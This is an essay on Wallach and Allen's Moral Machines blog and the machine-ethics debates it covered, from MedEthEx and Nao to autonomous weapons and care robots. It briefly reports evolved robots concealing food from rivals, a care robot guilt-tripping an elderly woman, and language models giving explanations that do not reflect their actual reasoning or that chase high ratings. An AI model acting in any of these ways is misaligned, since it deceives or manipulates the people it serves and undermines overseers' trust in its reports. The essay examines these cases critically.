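# The Moral Machines blog of Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen

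## What the blog was and what it meant by a moral machine

Moral Machines was a blog about machine ethics, the study of how to make machines' own behaviour ethically acceptable. The ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen started it in October 2008 as a companion to their book *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, which Oxford University Press published on 13 November 2008 with a copyright date of 2009. They posted most often between late 2008 and the end of 2010. Many posts are long newspaper excerpts with a line or two of introduction. Others are Wallach and Allen's own writing: the full introduction to the book, replies to journalists, and short notes in which they tried out their ideas on examples such as voting machines and lifts.

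### The authors and their book

In 2008 Allen was a professor of history and philosophy of science, and of cognitive science, at Indiana University. Wallach was a consultant and writer with a post at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and had earlier run computer consulting firms. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Gerhard Dabringer, Allen (2010) said he was not an ethicist. He had worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken postgraduate courses in computer science. When an artificial intelligence journal invited him to write an article, he chose to write about how to make a machine behave ethically, a problem that one of the field's pioneers had set for philosophers. In the Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines with Colin Allen*, a 2022 conversation with Wallach, he said he could no longer find the pioneer's remark.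 Allen brought in Gary Varner, an ethicist, and with Jason Zinser they published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" in 2000.

Starting in 2002, a workshop in Baden-Baden, Germany, brought together people interested in ethical decision-making by humans and machines. The consultant and psychologist Iva Smit chaired it, Wallach joined her as co-chair in later years, and Allen was a participant. The three then wrote *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), which set out much of the case that the book would make. The book's introduction repeats whole paragraphs of the article with slight changes.

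Wallach and Allen organised the book around three questions: whether the world needs machines that make moral decisions, whether people want them, and how engineers and philosophers should design them. Most of the chapters are about design, including the contrast between programming a moral theory from the top down and letting moral capacities develop from the bottom up. They wrote that they had no talent for futurism and did not know whether the barriers to full artificial intelligence were real or illusory. Their argument depends instead on their belief that market and political forces would prevail over critics who wanted to give up dangerous technologies altogether. They concluded that somebody had to work on making the machines behave well. Readers who think a ban is feasible have less reason to accept this argument.

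### The archive and its dates

Wallach and Allen (2008) opened the blog on 5 October with the text of the book's introduction, the earliest post in the archive. On 13 October they added the publisher's press release, a description of the book, and an article called "6 Ways to Build Robots that Will Not Harm Humans", whose last line directs readers to the blog. On 16 October, four weeks before the book went on sale, they posted a favourable review from *Library Journal*.

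The stored copies have gaps. On 24 October, Wallach and Allen (2008) reported a Pentagon request for software to let teams of robots find people indoors. That post is on the monthly page for October 2008 but missing from the yearly page. Only the headings of some other posts remain, including the one from February in which Wallach and Allen (2009) announced a review of their book in *Nature*.

By 2012 Wallach and Allen were posting less often. On 6 January Wallach and Allen (2012) admitted that "we are falling behind in maintaining this blog", having taken twelve days to mention a column that Allen had published in *The New York Times* on Christmas Day. They put up five posts that day and six more by August, though only the date remains of the last, from 9 August. The last two posts on the home page (Wallach and Allen, 2013) are from November 2013. In the first, on the 23rd, the writer apologised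 for neglecting the site and recommended William Hertling's science-fiction novel *The Last Firewall*. The second, two days later, points to a filmed debate on lethal autonomous robots between the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the philosopher Robert Sparrow.

### What they published

October 2010 gives a manageable sample of the busy period. Wallach and Allen (2010) put up seven posts that month:

| Date | Subject | Whose words |
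|---|---|---|
| 2 October | American drone strikes in Pakistan, 21 of them in September, a monthly record | A news story, without comment |
| 10 October | Google's seven driverless cars | A short summary, then a newspaper excerpt |
| 11 October | NELL, a program at Carnegie Mellon University that learns facts by reading the web | One approving remark, then a newspaper excerpt |
| 17 October | A *Scientific American* article on programming ethical principles into the robot Nao | Congratulations and commentary around an excerpt |
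| 17 October | An opinion poll on outlawing deception by robots | Two sentences of their own |
| 24 October | Ten developments in unmanned warfare | A quoted blurb with a link |
| 26 October | Ten robots "you can actually date" | A one-line joke |

Only the Nao post is about a machine with built-in moral principles. Michael and Susan Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, had programmed the robot to remind patients to take their medicine. A physician tells it how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and the robot works out when to remind the patient and when to alert the physician. The rest of the month's news is mostly about machines gaining abilities or weapons. That fits the book's argument, which starts from what ordinary machines already do.

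In other months the blog served as a noticeboard for a small field. Wallach and Allen posted a call for papers for a workshop in Kobe on roboethics, Gianmarco Veruggio's name for the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. In April Wallach and Allen (2009) posted another call for papers, for a journal issue on what trying to build moral robots might teach about human ethics, and printed their own letter to the *Wilson Quarterly* on robots in war. They also collected reviews of the book and recorded their press appearances. On 28 November Wallach and Allen (2010) noted a front-page *New York Times* article on military robots that quoted Wallach.

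Some of that press coverage needed correcting. In November 2008 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the Pentagon had hired a British scientist to help build robot soldiers that would not commit war crimes. It was evidently Allen who replied on the blog that the story greatly exaggerated his role, and that he had been an outside consultant on a report that Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney wrote for the US Navy. *New Scientist* adapted the "6 Ways" article the same month, and some readers concluded that the pair were proposing six easy recipes, which the journalist had then criticised. Wallach and Allen pointed out that they had written both the strategies and the criticisms.

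The blog also published other researchers. Ten days after the book came out, it ran a rebuttal from the Andersons titled "For the record...". They complained that Wallach and Allen had misrepresented their work, and listed errors. One was that the book named the wrong set of duties in its account of MedEthEx, their program for medical ethics.

### Artificial moral agents

An artificial moral agent, or AMA, is a robot or program that takes moral considerations into account in choosing what to do. Wallach and Allen used the word "(ro)bot" to cover both physical robots and software agents, and Wallach says in his 2009 article *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that they coined it. Allen compared the label "artificial" with its use in "artificial sweeteners", which are not sugars, and thought that without it people might lose sight of their own part in shaping these systems. Some critics objected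 to the word "agent" because they thought it relieved the machines' makers of responsibility.

Wallach and Allen place machines on two scales: autonomy, or how far a machine acts without direct human oversight, and sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A machine low on both has only operational morality, meaning that its moral significance lies wholly with the people who design and use it. Machines higher up have functional morality, their own capacity to assess moral considerations and respond to them. Full moral agency, which humans have, lies beyond that. Allen cautioned that these distinctions are not hard and fast. He described decisions in cases of operational morality as "largely" in the designers' hands, while the book's introduction has "entirely".

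A machine needs to move from operational to functional morality when its designers can no longer foresee the situations it will meet. In a closed environment with few options, they can list the situations and specify the right action for each, but in an open one the machine has to pick out the ethically relevant features itself. Allen and colleagues add that hundreds of engineers in different firms and teams work on the components, so it may be that nobody understands how the assembled system will respond to new inputs. Training engineers in ethics is worthwhile, but they still cannot specify the right action for a situation none of them imagined. The first strategy in the "6 Ways" article is instead to keep machines out of such situations ("Keep them in stupid situations"). Wallach and Allen rated its chance of success "Extremely Low" because engineers were already building systems whose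 actions they could not always predict.

Autonomy can also grow while sensitivity stays at zero. Allen and colleagues recount a mild case that happened to Allen. He drove from Texas to California without using a certain credit card, and when he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the card company's computer flagged his account because a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home, with no spending along the way, looked suspicious. Allen phoned the company, and an employee listened to his story and removed the flag. The program had enough autonomy to leave a driver without fuel, but no means of registering that this might matter. The three authors ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a loved one a life-saving operation. By 2010, in Allen's judgement, machines were operating in more open environments with less oversight, while relatively little work was going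 into the sensitivity that functional morality would need.

None of this requires a machine to be conscious or have free will, and Wallach and Allen deliberately set those questions aside, mainly for a practical reason. Allen and colleagues allow that a computer that causes harm in ignorance may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but its blamelessness does little to protect the people who might get hurt. Wallach and Allen wanted engineers to produce artificial morality, meaning machines that act as if they were moral agents. The philosopher Anthony Beavers, whose review they reprinted on the blog, quotes the book's strongest statement of this position, that "functional equivalence of behavior" is all that can matter for the practical business of design.

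They also disagreed with each other. Allen and colleagues had already recorded a difference of opinion over whether a computer with the right program could properly be said to have a mind. In the Carnegie Council conversation, Wallach described Allen as a functionalist, roughly someone who thinks that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, and said that Allen therefore believed moral machines were possible in principle. Wallach was sceptical. They had put in the book only what both could accept, which Wallach now thought was perhaps one of its greatest failings.

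Leaving consciousness out works well enough for judging results. Allen, Varner and Zinser had suggested a Moral Turing Test, modelled on Alan Turing's proposal that an interrogator try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In the moral version, the interrogator reads paired descriptions of a human's action and a machine's, with identifying clues removed. The machine fails if the interrogator picks it out more often than chance. Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that this standard might be too low, since human conduct is a poor benchmark. Consciousness is harder to leave out when designing a machine. If a machine needs something like emotion or awareness to recognise distress or give it due weight, its designers face consciousness as an engineering problem. Wallach and Allen knew this, and left open whether emotions, sociability and consciousness would prove essential to AMAs.

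### The lift and the emergency at home

"Elevators and Ethics" (Wallach and Allen, 2010), posted on 13 January, is a good test of the definitions. It began with a radio item about lift controllers that compute in real time where to stop to minimise passengers' waiting time. A company was developing a smartphone application that would signal to the controller that a passenger was a few minutes away. The writer noticed that this could be used for surveillance but was more interested in how the system could distinguish someone leaving work on an errand from someone with a medical emergency at home, who might justify a "less efficient" decision.

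Suppose a lift can go first to a floor where five people are waiting, or first to a floor where one woman waits alone. If it fetches the five first, they wait 20 seconds each and she waits 80, an average of 30 seconds. If it fetches her first, she waits 30 seconds and the others wait 70 each, an average of about 63. A controller that minimises the average will always fetch her last. If the controller gives her wait a weight of *k*, the weighted totals are 100 + 80*k* for fetching the five first and 350 + 30*k* for fetching her first, so it will fetch her first only if *k* is greater than 5.

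Someone has to supply that number. If the designers add an emergency button to the application and fix the weight at ten, the lift still has only operational morality, because they foresaw the case and decided how much it should count, and the passenger declares it. If the controller itself infers that a trip is urgent and sets the weight to suit, it has a small measure of functional morality. It would then need information about who is waiting, what has happened at home, whether fifty seconds will make any difference, and whether one of the other five is in worse trouble. It would also need some check on people who invent emergencies. Much of this information could come only from reading passengers' messages or following their movements, so surveillance, which the writer mentioned in passing, would become the main drawback.

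The exception is easy to defend. Fifty seconds matters little to five people on their way to lunch, and a human lift operator could have granted it to anyone who asked. But a button provides most of the same benefit. Designers can foresee that passengers will have emergencies, a lift has very few options, and Allen expected designers to be able to settle the right action in advance in closed settings like this one. The case for functional morality is stronger where nobody could have foreseen the need for a button. The post's writer saw no reason why engineers could not make such machines better at detecting and responding to contingencies, but asked, without answering, what dangers this might bring.

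## Top-down and bottom-up ways of building a moral machine

Designers who want a machine to have functional morality must decide where its moral standards will come from. Wallach and Allen described two main approaches. In a top-down approach, designers start from a stated ethical theory or set of rules and build a system that computes what the theory or rules require. In a bottom-up approach, they let moral capacities emerge through learning, development or simulated evolution. Wallach and Allen found serious limits in both and favoured a hybrid of explicit principles and learned dispositions.

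### Rules and theories

Trolley problems are a common test for top-down systems. In the version that opens the 2006 article by Allen and colleagues, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless its driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a bystander off a bridge onto the track. People react to the two cases differently, even though the number of lives at stake is the same.

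On 1 September Wallach and Allen (2009) linked to papers by the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, who had written logic programs to judge such cases. The programs work out the consequences of each action, discard any action that breaks a moral constraint, and rank the rest by preference. Pereira and Saptawijaya used the principle of double effect, which allows a person to cause harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. The principle permits steering the trolley, because the lone worker's death does nothing to save the five, but forbids pushing the bystander. Anyone can check which rule produced the verdict, which is an advantage over a learned system. But the programmers had to describe each case in advance, including the causal links that make a death a means or a side effect, whereas a driverless train would have to work out those links from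 its sensors.

Allen and colleagues saw two more general problems. Ethical principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none at all. The consequences of any action are also essentially limitless, so no program can compute them all. If an action has ten possible outcomes, and each of those has ten more, a program looking six steps ahead has a million outcomes to assess.

Utilitarian arithmetic is easy once somebody has forecast the effects of each action. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a utilitarian program called Jeremy that leaves the forecasting to its user. For each person affected by an action, the user estimates the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from +2 to −2, and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. An action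 that is very likely to please one person somewhat, and somewhat likely to displease another greatly, scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2), or −0.2. The three researchers gave up the theory because it could justify killing one person to save five.

Engineers can also treat ethics as a set of constraints on a program. Some constraints may be absolute, while others are prima facie duties, which bind unless a stronger duty outweighs them. Allen and colleagues thought this could produce a "bounded morality", which would be adequate as long as the machine met only the kinds of situation its designers had predicted.

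### Learning and evolution

Bottom-up methods spare designers from writing a complete theory, but the learning systems of the time made elementary mistakes. In October 2010 Wallach and Allen quoted a newspaper's account of NELL, a program that learned facts by reading the web. Its researchers had given it 10 to 15 true examples for each category and left it to find more. It classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good. Because it had read the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", when it read about someone deleting files, it inferred that files were probably baked goods too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, said this started an "avalanche of mistakes".

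NELL ran without help for six months and did well in most categories, but its accuracy was much lower in about a quarter of them. The researchers then began spending about five minutes on each category every two weeks to correct blatant errors. Wallach and Allen presented the story as a sign of progress and drew no moral lesson from it. The same kind of error would be more troublesome in a moral learner. Anybody can see that a computer file is not a cake, but if a program picked up from its reading that some people's complaints deserve less attention, the people checking it might miss the error or agree with it.

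Simulated evolution can go wrong in another way. On 6 September Wallach and Allen quoted a report on Swiss robots with cameras and rings of lights, which foraged in an arena containing two food sources. The researchers evolved the robots' control systems instead of writing them. Within a few hundred generations the robots could find food efficiently, but there was not enough for all of them. Some evolved to follow the light that others gave off near food, and in some cases pushed those robots aside. The robots whose light revealed the food nearly died out. Their successors emitted confusing patterns of light or stopped emitting light.

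In November Wallach and Allen (2009) linked to an article that called this behaviour deceit. That may be too strong a word, since the robots needed no intention to mislead. Nobody had programmed them to conceal the food, but robots that revealed it got less of it and left fewer descendants, so selection rewarded concealment. Researchers who wanted honest robots would have to reward honesty instead, and they would first have to decide, top-down, what counts as honest.

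Allen and colleagues nevertheless thought that a developmental approach, based on how children acquire a sense of morality, might be the most feasible. They added that this process is unreliable even in humans.

### The six strategies

In the "6 Ways" article of 13 October 2008, Wallach and Allen assessed both approaches for a general audience, along with two ways of avoiding the problem altogether:

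| Strategy | Their rating | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep robots in "stupid situations", where designers can predict every consequence | Extremely low | Engineers already build systems they cannot always predict, and customers want more of them |
| Keep dangerous weapons away from them | Too late | Cruise missiles and Predator drones already exist, though governments might still restrict the weapons or their use |
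| Program them with rules, such as the Ten Commandments or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics | Moderate | Rules conflict and need interpreting, but can work in very limited settings |
| Program them with one principle, such as the greatest good for the greatest number | Moderate | Philosophers dispute every such principle, and applying one takes a great deal of knowledge, time and computing power |
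| Educate them like children | Promising | The strategy needs technological breakthroughs, because the available learning tools are very limited |
| Give them empathy, emotions and the ability to read social cues | No separate rating | These would improve the rules, the single principle and the education, but could not guarantee safety alone |

The article uses Asimov's fiction, in which robots must not harm people and must obey them, to show the trouble with rules. Two people may give a robot conflicting orders, and a robot may not know that a surgeon holding a knife over a patient means no harm. Wallach and Allen also argued against relying on a single principle, pointing out that someone willing to sacrifice one life to save five would still not want a doctor to kill a healthy person in the waiting room for organs.

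The ratings are informed guesses with no stated method. The doubts are Wallach and Allen's own, as they clarified on 18 November after the *New Scientist* version confused some readers. They rated education most hopefully, although they thought its tools were poor. For the next five to ten years, they expected engineers to build machines for limited settings, such as finance, medicine and the home, and to try different strategies in each. Engineers could then combine the strategies that worked best.

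### Virtue as a model

Wallach and Allen turned to Aristotle for a principled way to combine the approaches. He thought that good actions come from good character. *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), the eighth chapter of their book, presents virtues as a hybrid of the two approaches. People can describe a virtue explicitly, as in a top-down approach, but they seem to acquire it from the bottom up. For example, the designers of a care robot could write down that it should be honest and kind. The robot might still need many conversations to learn how to give a frightened patient bad news, and the designers could use the written description to judge its progress.

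The Andersons preferred theories that specify the right action. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), they explained that they were concerned with what machines do, not with their metaphysical status. A practical advantage is that a hospital can check whether a robot reminded a patient at the right time more easily than whether it has a kind character, though only if someone already knows what the right time was. Wallach and Allen turned to virtues because they doubted that theories could specify the right action in every situation.

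Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, wrote that people take children's moral development seriously because they hope children will eventually become full moral agents. He asked what the equivalent would be for a partly formed artificial moral agent, and whether anyone could give a comparable account of its moral education. He thought the book had left these questions out.

The objection applies most directly to the idea of educating a robot like a child. Parents usually give children more responsibility as their judgement improves, and children learn to question what their parents taught them. A robot trained to reproduce approved responses may neither develop better judgement nor learn to question its training. Wallach and Allen could reply that functional morality falls short of full moral agency, and that Pritchard sets the standard too high by describing the book as being about machines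 that can be held morally accountable. That reply is fair, but it weakens the comparison with children. If the robot will never become a full moral agent, its owners need some other way to decide how much to trust it and when they can stop supervising it.

### The Andersons' rebuttal

In their rebuttal of 23 November 2008, the Andersons welcomed a book on machine ethics but were "dismayed" by its treatment of their work. Their complaints are easier to judge with some knowledge of how MedEthEx works.

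MedEthEx advises on a single kind of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option receives a score from −2, for a serious violation, to +2 on each of three prima facie duties: preventing harm, promoting the patient's welfare and respecting the patient's autonomy. In one case, a man's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Trying again scores +2, +2 and −1 on the three duties, and accepting his decision scores −2, −2 and +2. According to the researchers, the correct answer is to accept his decision, because it is fully autonomous.

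Anderson and colleagues gave the program four cases with the correct answers, and it inferred a general rule that the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. Under the rule, the health worker should accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases the scoring system allows and try again in the other seven. The rule gave the answers the researchers considered correct in all 14 cases not used for training. This is modest evidence, since the cases are all variations on one dilemma and the project's own ethicist helped to supply the answers.

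The Andersons accused the book of equivocating on the word "principles" on page 97, where it dismisses Susan Anderson's view. In medical ethics, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress use the word for four broad duties. The Andersons agreed that these duties can conflict, and said this was why they treated them as prima facie. They hoped to find a decision principle, a further rule for settling the conflicts. The 2006 article clearly distinguishes the duties from the decision principle, so the charge is sound if the book argues as the Andersons report, because conflict among the duties does not show that no rule can settle it.

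The Andersons' method depends on ethicists agreeing about particular cases. They accepted this, and wrote that without any such agreement "there is no ethics to be programmed into, or learned by, a machine". They thought machines should not act in areas where people disagree about the right action. That restriction protects the method, but it also rules out many of the decisions for which people might want moral guidance.

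Their corrections about MedEthEx are correct. The book said that the program used the duties proposed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, but the 2006 article shows that it used Beauchamp and Childress's four. The confusion is understandable, because three of the four are also on Ross's list and the article discusses Ross at length. Ross's list lacks the fourth, respect for autonomy, and without it the dilemma about refusing treatment would disappear. The book also made a minor mistake in describing the program's learning system as based on the programming language Prolog. MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from positive and negative examples, which is not tied to any one language.

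The Andersons' objection to the label "top-down" was weaker. They wrote that their current approach assumed no particular duties and no particular features of ethical dilemmas. But in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published the following year, they acknowledged that their work to date had assumed a particular set of duties and that they planned to lift this assumption later. Wallach and Allen could only describe the programs that existed when they wrote. MedEthEx was still not purely top-down, because it learned from cases how to balance the duties. The Andersons' website, Machine Ethics, describes a later method in which the duties themselves come from cases on which people agree.

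Wallach and Allen did not reply to the criticism in the surviving posts from the rest of 2008. They had devoted a separate post to it, and two years later they congratulated "our colleagues Michael and Susan Anderson" on their work with the robot Nao.

### Nao and the missed dose

Nao is a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. It can find a patient, bring a medicine, speak, and email an overseer, who would usually be a physician. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the possible harm from missing it, and how soon that harm would come. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit the medicine could bring and how long the patient would take to lose it. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each action would satisfy or violate the same three duties as in MedEthEx, and it updates the results as time passes.

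Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dose is due at noon and that missing it would cause harm that rises steadily to 2 after eight hours. There is no separate benefit to consider. After *t* hours, reminding the patient scores *t*/4 for preventing harm and staying silent scores −*t*/4, a difference of *t*/2. If the robot acts when the difference reaches 1, the threshold for harm in the MedEthEx rule, it will remind her at 2 p.m. If she refuses, it starts the same calculation for alerting the physician and sends the email at 4 p.m. The robot interferes later when less is at stake. If the greatest possible harm were 1 instead of 2, the reminder would come at 4 p.m. and the email at 8 p.m.

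The example assumes that the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, since under the MedEthEx rule the robot would otherwise leave her alone. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) stated Nao's rule without this condition. Under their version, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Taken literally, this means the robot should challenge the man who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, although under the MedEthEx rule it would accept his decision. The omission matters because the Andersons assumed that Nao's patients were competent adults, who are the most likely to make fully autonomous refusals.

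Nao's designers combined the two approaches. They chose the duties in advance, used a learning program to work out from cases how to balance them, and then fixed the resulting rule in the robot. In operation, Nao works from the top down by following that rule. It does not develop a character through experience, as the virtue model would suggest. The fixed rule keeps it from drifting into errors like NELL's and lets it cite a principle when asked to justify itself, which Anderson and Anderson considered essential. But if the rule is wrong, Nao cannot learn that from its patients.

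### Language models

The distinction is still in use. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) turned it into a continuum from hard-coded rules to learning without any stated moral principle. They found that popular techniques lie at the extremes. They placed language models trained on human feedback at the learning end, because people rate or compare the models' answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Like Wallach and Allen, they argued for hybrids.

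Developers of language models also write principles down. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Such documents add a top-down element, but the ability to apply them comes from the bottom up. Unlike Jeremy, which adds up scores, a language model relies on what it has learned from a vast number of examples to interpret words such as "harm" and "honest". This is fairly close to Wallach and Allen's account of virtue, in which people can state what a good trait is but have to acquire it through experience.

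Language models are much harder to inspect than Nao, however. When Nao emails a physician, an engineer can trace the email back to Nao's rule and the figures that the physician entered. A language model may cite a written principle to justify an answer that it produced for some other reason, so its developers cannot take the explanation as proof that it followed the principle. They have to test it in many situations, including ones where a bad answer would earn a high rating. The researchers who worked on the Swiss robots had a similar problem on a small scale, when rewarding robots for finding food also taught them to hide it.

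## The news it followed: weapons, care robots and automated trading

Wallach and Allen's case for functional morality depends on machines meeting situations their designers did not foresee. Much of the news they posted was about machines that might meet such situations, including weapons, robots that look after people, and trading programs. But in several of these cases, something simpler than a moral machine would have helped, such as a price limit, a different script or an operator with less to do.

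### Could robots fight more ethically than soldiers?

On 24 November 2008 Wallach and Allen linked to a *New York Times* article about Ronald Arkin's view that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. Arkin argued that a robot, unlike a soldier, has no life to protect, so it need not shoot first when it is unsure who is approaching, and that it will not take revenge for a dead friend. He proposed to program the laws of war into robots as constraints that would block any unlawful attack.

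Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, thought this was far beyond existing technology. In an article in *Science*, which Wallach and Allen reprinted on 5 January 2009, he wrote that no computer system could tell combatants from innocent people at close quarters. A program needs a clear definition of a non-combatant, but the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Even with a better definition, a robot could not apply it reliably using its sensors, especially in a city full of insurgents. The robot would also have to recognise the huge number of situations in which it should not fire.

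Arkin was mainly concerned with whether robots would show restraint, and Sharkey with whether they could tell civilians from fighters. If soldiers shot, for example, seven of every 1,000 civilians they met, five by mistake and two in anger, a robot that never got angry would do better only if it mistook fewer than seven for fighters. Sharkey granted that experienced troops also find it hard to tell the two apart, so a robot would not have to be perfect to improve on them. But by his account, no robot in 2008 could do it at all.

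Arkin's case is stronger where there are no civilians. On 2 August Wallach and Allen (2010) posted extracts from testimony to a US House of Representatives committee. Edward Barrett, an ethics researcher at the US Naval Academy, advised the armed forces to begin with non-lethal weapons in areas that contained only combatants. He saw a possible exception for hunting submarines, where a system would have to identify friendly combatants, enemy combatants "and perhaps whales". Submarine hunting is close to the kind of closed environment in which designers can decide the right action in advance.

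Wallach and Allen did not fully side with either man. In their letter to the *Wilson Quarterly*, posted on 27 April 2009, they wrote that readers of their book might reasonably conclude that nobody could build adequate moral judgement into weapons. But they regretted that P. W. Singer, the defence analyst whose article they were answering, had not considered using artificial intelligence to reduce the ethical problems. They noted that the word "ethics" did not appear in the *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*, a Pentagon planning document. They wrote that autonomous robots unable to respect right and wrong were a bad idea in war and in the care of the elderly. They wanted national and international bodies to separate real dangers from speculative ones, but were unsure whether legislatures or the United Nations had the will to do it.

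The *Daily Telegraph* had made Wallach and Allen sound keener on robot soldiers than they were. On 30 November 2008 Allen corrected the newspaper's account of his role, but added that the story captured why people needed to think about the ethics now. Ten days later a software executive who had believed the story called for a version of the Geneva Conventions that engineers could use as design requirements. Wallach and Allen replied on 20 December that they were not advocating "getting robots to understand the rules of war", even as a practical approach to battlefield robots. Arkin's plan was much closer to what the executive wanted.

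### Easier wars and arms control

Lilia Moshkina and Arkin, from the same laboratory at Georgia Tech, ran an online opinion survey on lethal robots. It closed on 27 October 2007 with 430 full responses. Of the respondents, 234 had experience of robotics research, 127 of the military and 69 of policymaking. The remaining 116 had none of these and represented the general public. The figures add up to more than 430 because some people had more than one kind of experience.

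Wallach and Allen reported the roboticists' answers on 21 November 2008. The roboticists generally thought the benefits of using robots in war outweighed the risks, but found robots less acceptable as control passed from people to machines. Sixty-seven per cent thought robots would make wars easier or much easier to start, perhaps because fewer soldiers would die.

The respondents were volunteers, so their views may not represent roboticists in general, and those views are only weak evidence about what causes wars. They still point to a gap in Arkin's argument. If robots halved the number of civilians killed in each war but governments fought three times as many wars, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%. Singer raised the same worry in an article that Wallach and Allen excerpted in February 2009. He quoted Lawrence Korb, a supporter of unmanned weapons, who feared that people would more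 readily back the use of force if it seemed to require no sacrifice from them.

Some military officials shared the concern. On 18 April Wallach and Allen (2011) quoted a newspaper report on an internal study by the British Ministry of Defence's think tank. The think tank's staff warned that removing some of the horror of war, or keeping it at a distance, might make war more likely, and that Britain had to decide quickly what counted as "acceptable machine behaviour". The previous May, by contrast, Wallach and Allen (2010) had posted a memorandum in which a senior Pentagon official asked a task force to find "more aggressive applications of autonomy".

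Sharkey wanted to restrict the weapons instead of improving their conduct. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. *Mission Statement* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2009) called for international talks on limiting military robots. It proposed that the talks consider a ban on armed autonomous systems, since "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". Wallach and Allen passed on the news through an article in *The Times* headed "Can you give a drone a conscience?"

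A year later Wallach, Allen and Arkin all took part in the committee's three-day workshop in Berlin. Wallach and Allen posted part of the resulting statement, whose signatories wanted controls on remotely operated weapons as well as autonomous ones and insisted that at least one person be legally accountable for every decision to use force. Wallach and Allen described it as a "strong call" but did not say whether they agreed. According to ICRAC's *Moral Machines Guru takes moral high ground on autonomous weapons*, Wallach later came to regard autonomous weapons as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves.

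### People in the loop

Armed forces usually answered such worries by promising to keep a human in the loop, so that a person would have to approve a machine's critical decisions. In their letter, Wallach and Allen agreed with Singer that this safeguard was already an illusion. Singer quoted a retired colonel, Thomas Adams, who thought the human was becoming a supervisor who would step in only if the system malfunctioned. Sharkey argued that one soldier cannot control several robots at once, yet the US Army planned to enable one soldier to launch large robot attacks.

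People in the loop also make mistakes. In February 2010, US helicopters killed 23 Afghan civilians after a Predator drone's operator failed to pass on crucial information about a crowd of villagers. There were solid reports that children were present, but the drone's team was watching video while following dozens of text and radio exchanges. Wallach and Allen quoted the story on 18 January 2011, under a headline that wrongly blamed drones for the killing.

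They had also reported on Air Force doctor Anthony Tvaryanas's study of 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents. In 57% of the incidents involving crew error, the crew seemed to have misjudged the aircraft's surroundings. The writer of that post expected such findings to encourage more autonomy in drones. More autonomy might help a pilot who cannot feel the aircraft move. It would have done less for the Afghan villagers, because the team already had the reports about children and needed fewer distractions while deciding how to respond to those reports.

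Driverless cars raised a similar difficulty. By October 2010 Google's seven test cars had driven 1,000 miles without human intervention and more than 140,000 miles with occasional help. Wallach and Allen quoted a newspaper account of the engineers' argument that a robot driver reacts faster than a person and does not get drunk or sleepy, and that car accidents had killed more than 37,000 people in the United States in 2008. The law required a person to be in control, but the newspaper's reporter wondered what that would mean if the person trusted the car and stopped paying attention near a school. In May 2011 Wallach and Allen wrote about Google's lobbying in Nevada for a bill to license driverless cars and for an exemption that would let the person behind the wheel send text messages, which would make that person a poor safeguard. They did not suggest giving the cars moral capacities in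 either post.

### Robots that look after people

A post of 7 November 2008 describes a video of a simple mobile robot that sets and gives reminders, shown at a symposium on artificial intelligence in the care of the elderly. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, asks to see the empty pill box, and lectures her on the medicine's importance. A relative watches over the internet. The robot also promises to tell her when her favourite show and "the game" are on. When it does, she has company and tells it to go away. It replies, "You don't love me anymore", and slinks off, to the delight of her guests.

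The post's writer objected to all of this. If the woman is a competent adult, the lecture shows little respect for her autonomy. Nothing in the video shows that she has agreed to let her relative watch her, or even knows about it. The robot does not seem able to decide when a more important duty should override a promise. Its parting remark encourages a vulnerable person to expect a loving relationship that the robot cannot provide. The writer concluded that if even such a simple robot could do all this, concern about the ethics of autonomous systems was overdue.

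Most of these faults are easy to fix. Designers can delete the lecture and the joke, and have the robot ask the woman's permission before it lets a relative watch. Promises are harder, because the robot may have to decide whether to announce a football match when she is asleep, unwell or on the phone receiving bad news, and no designer could list every exception. The Andersons' robot Nao could work out when a missed dose justified interrupting a patient, but it needed a physician to enter the figures, and no physician will supply figures for a television programme.

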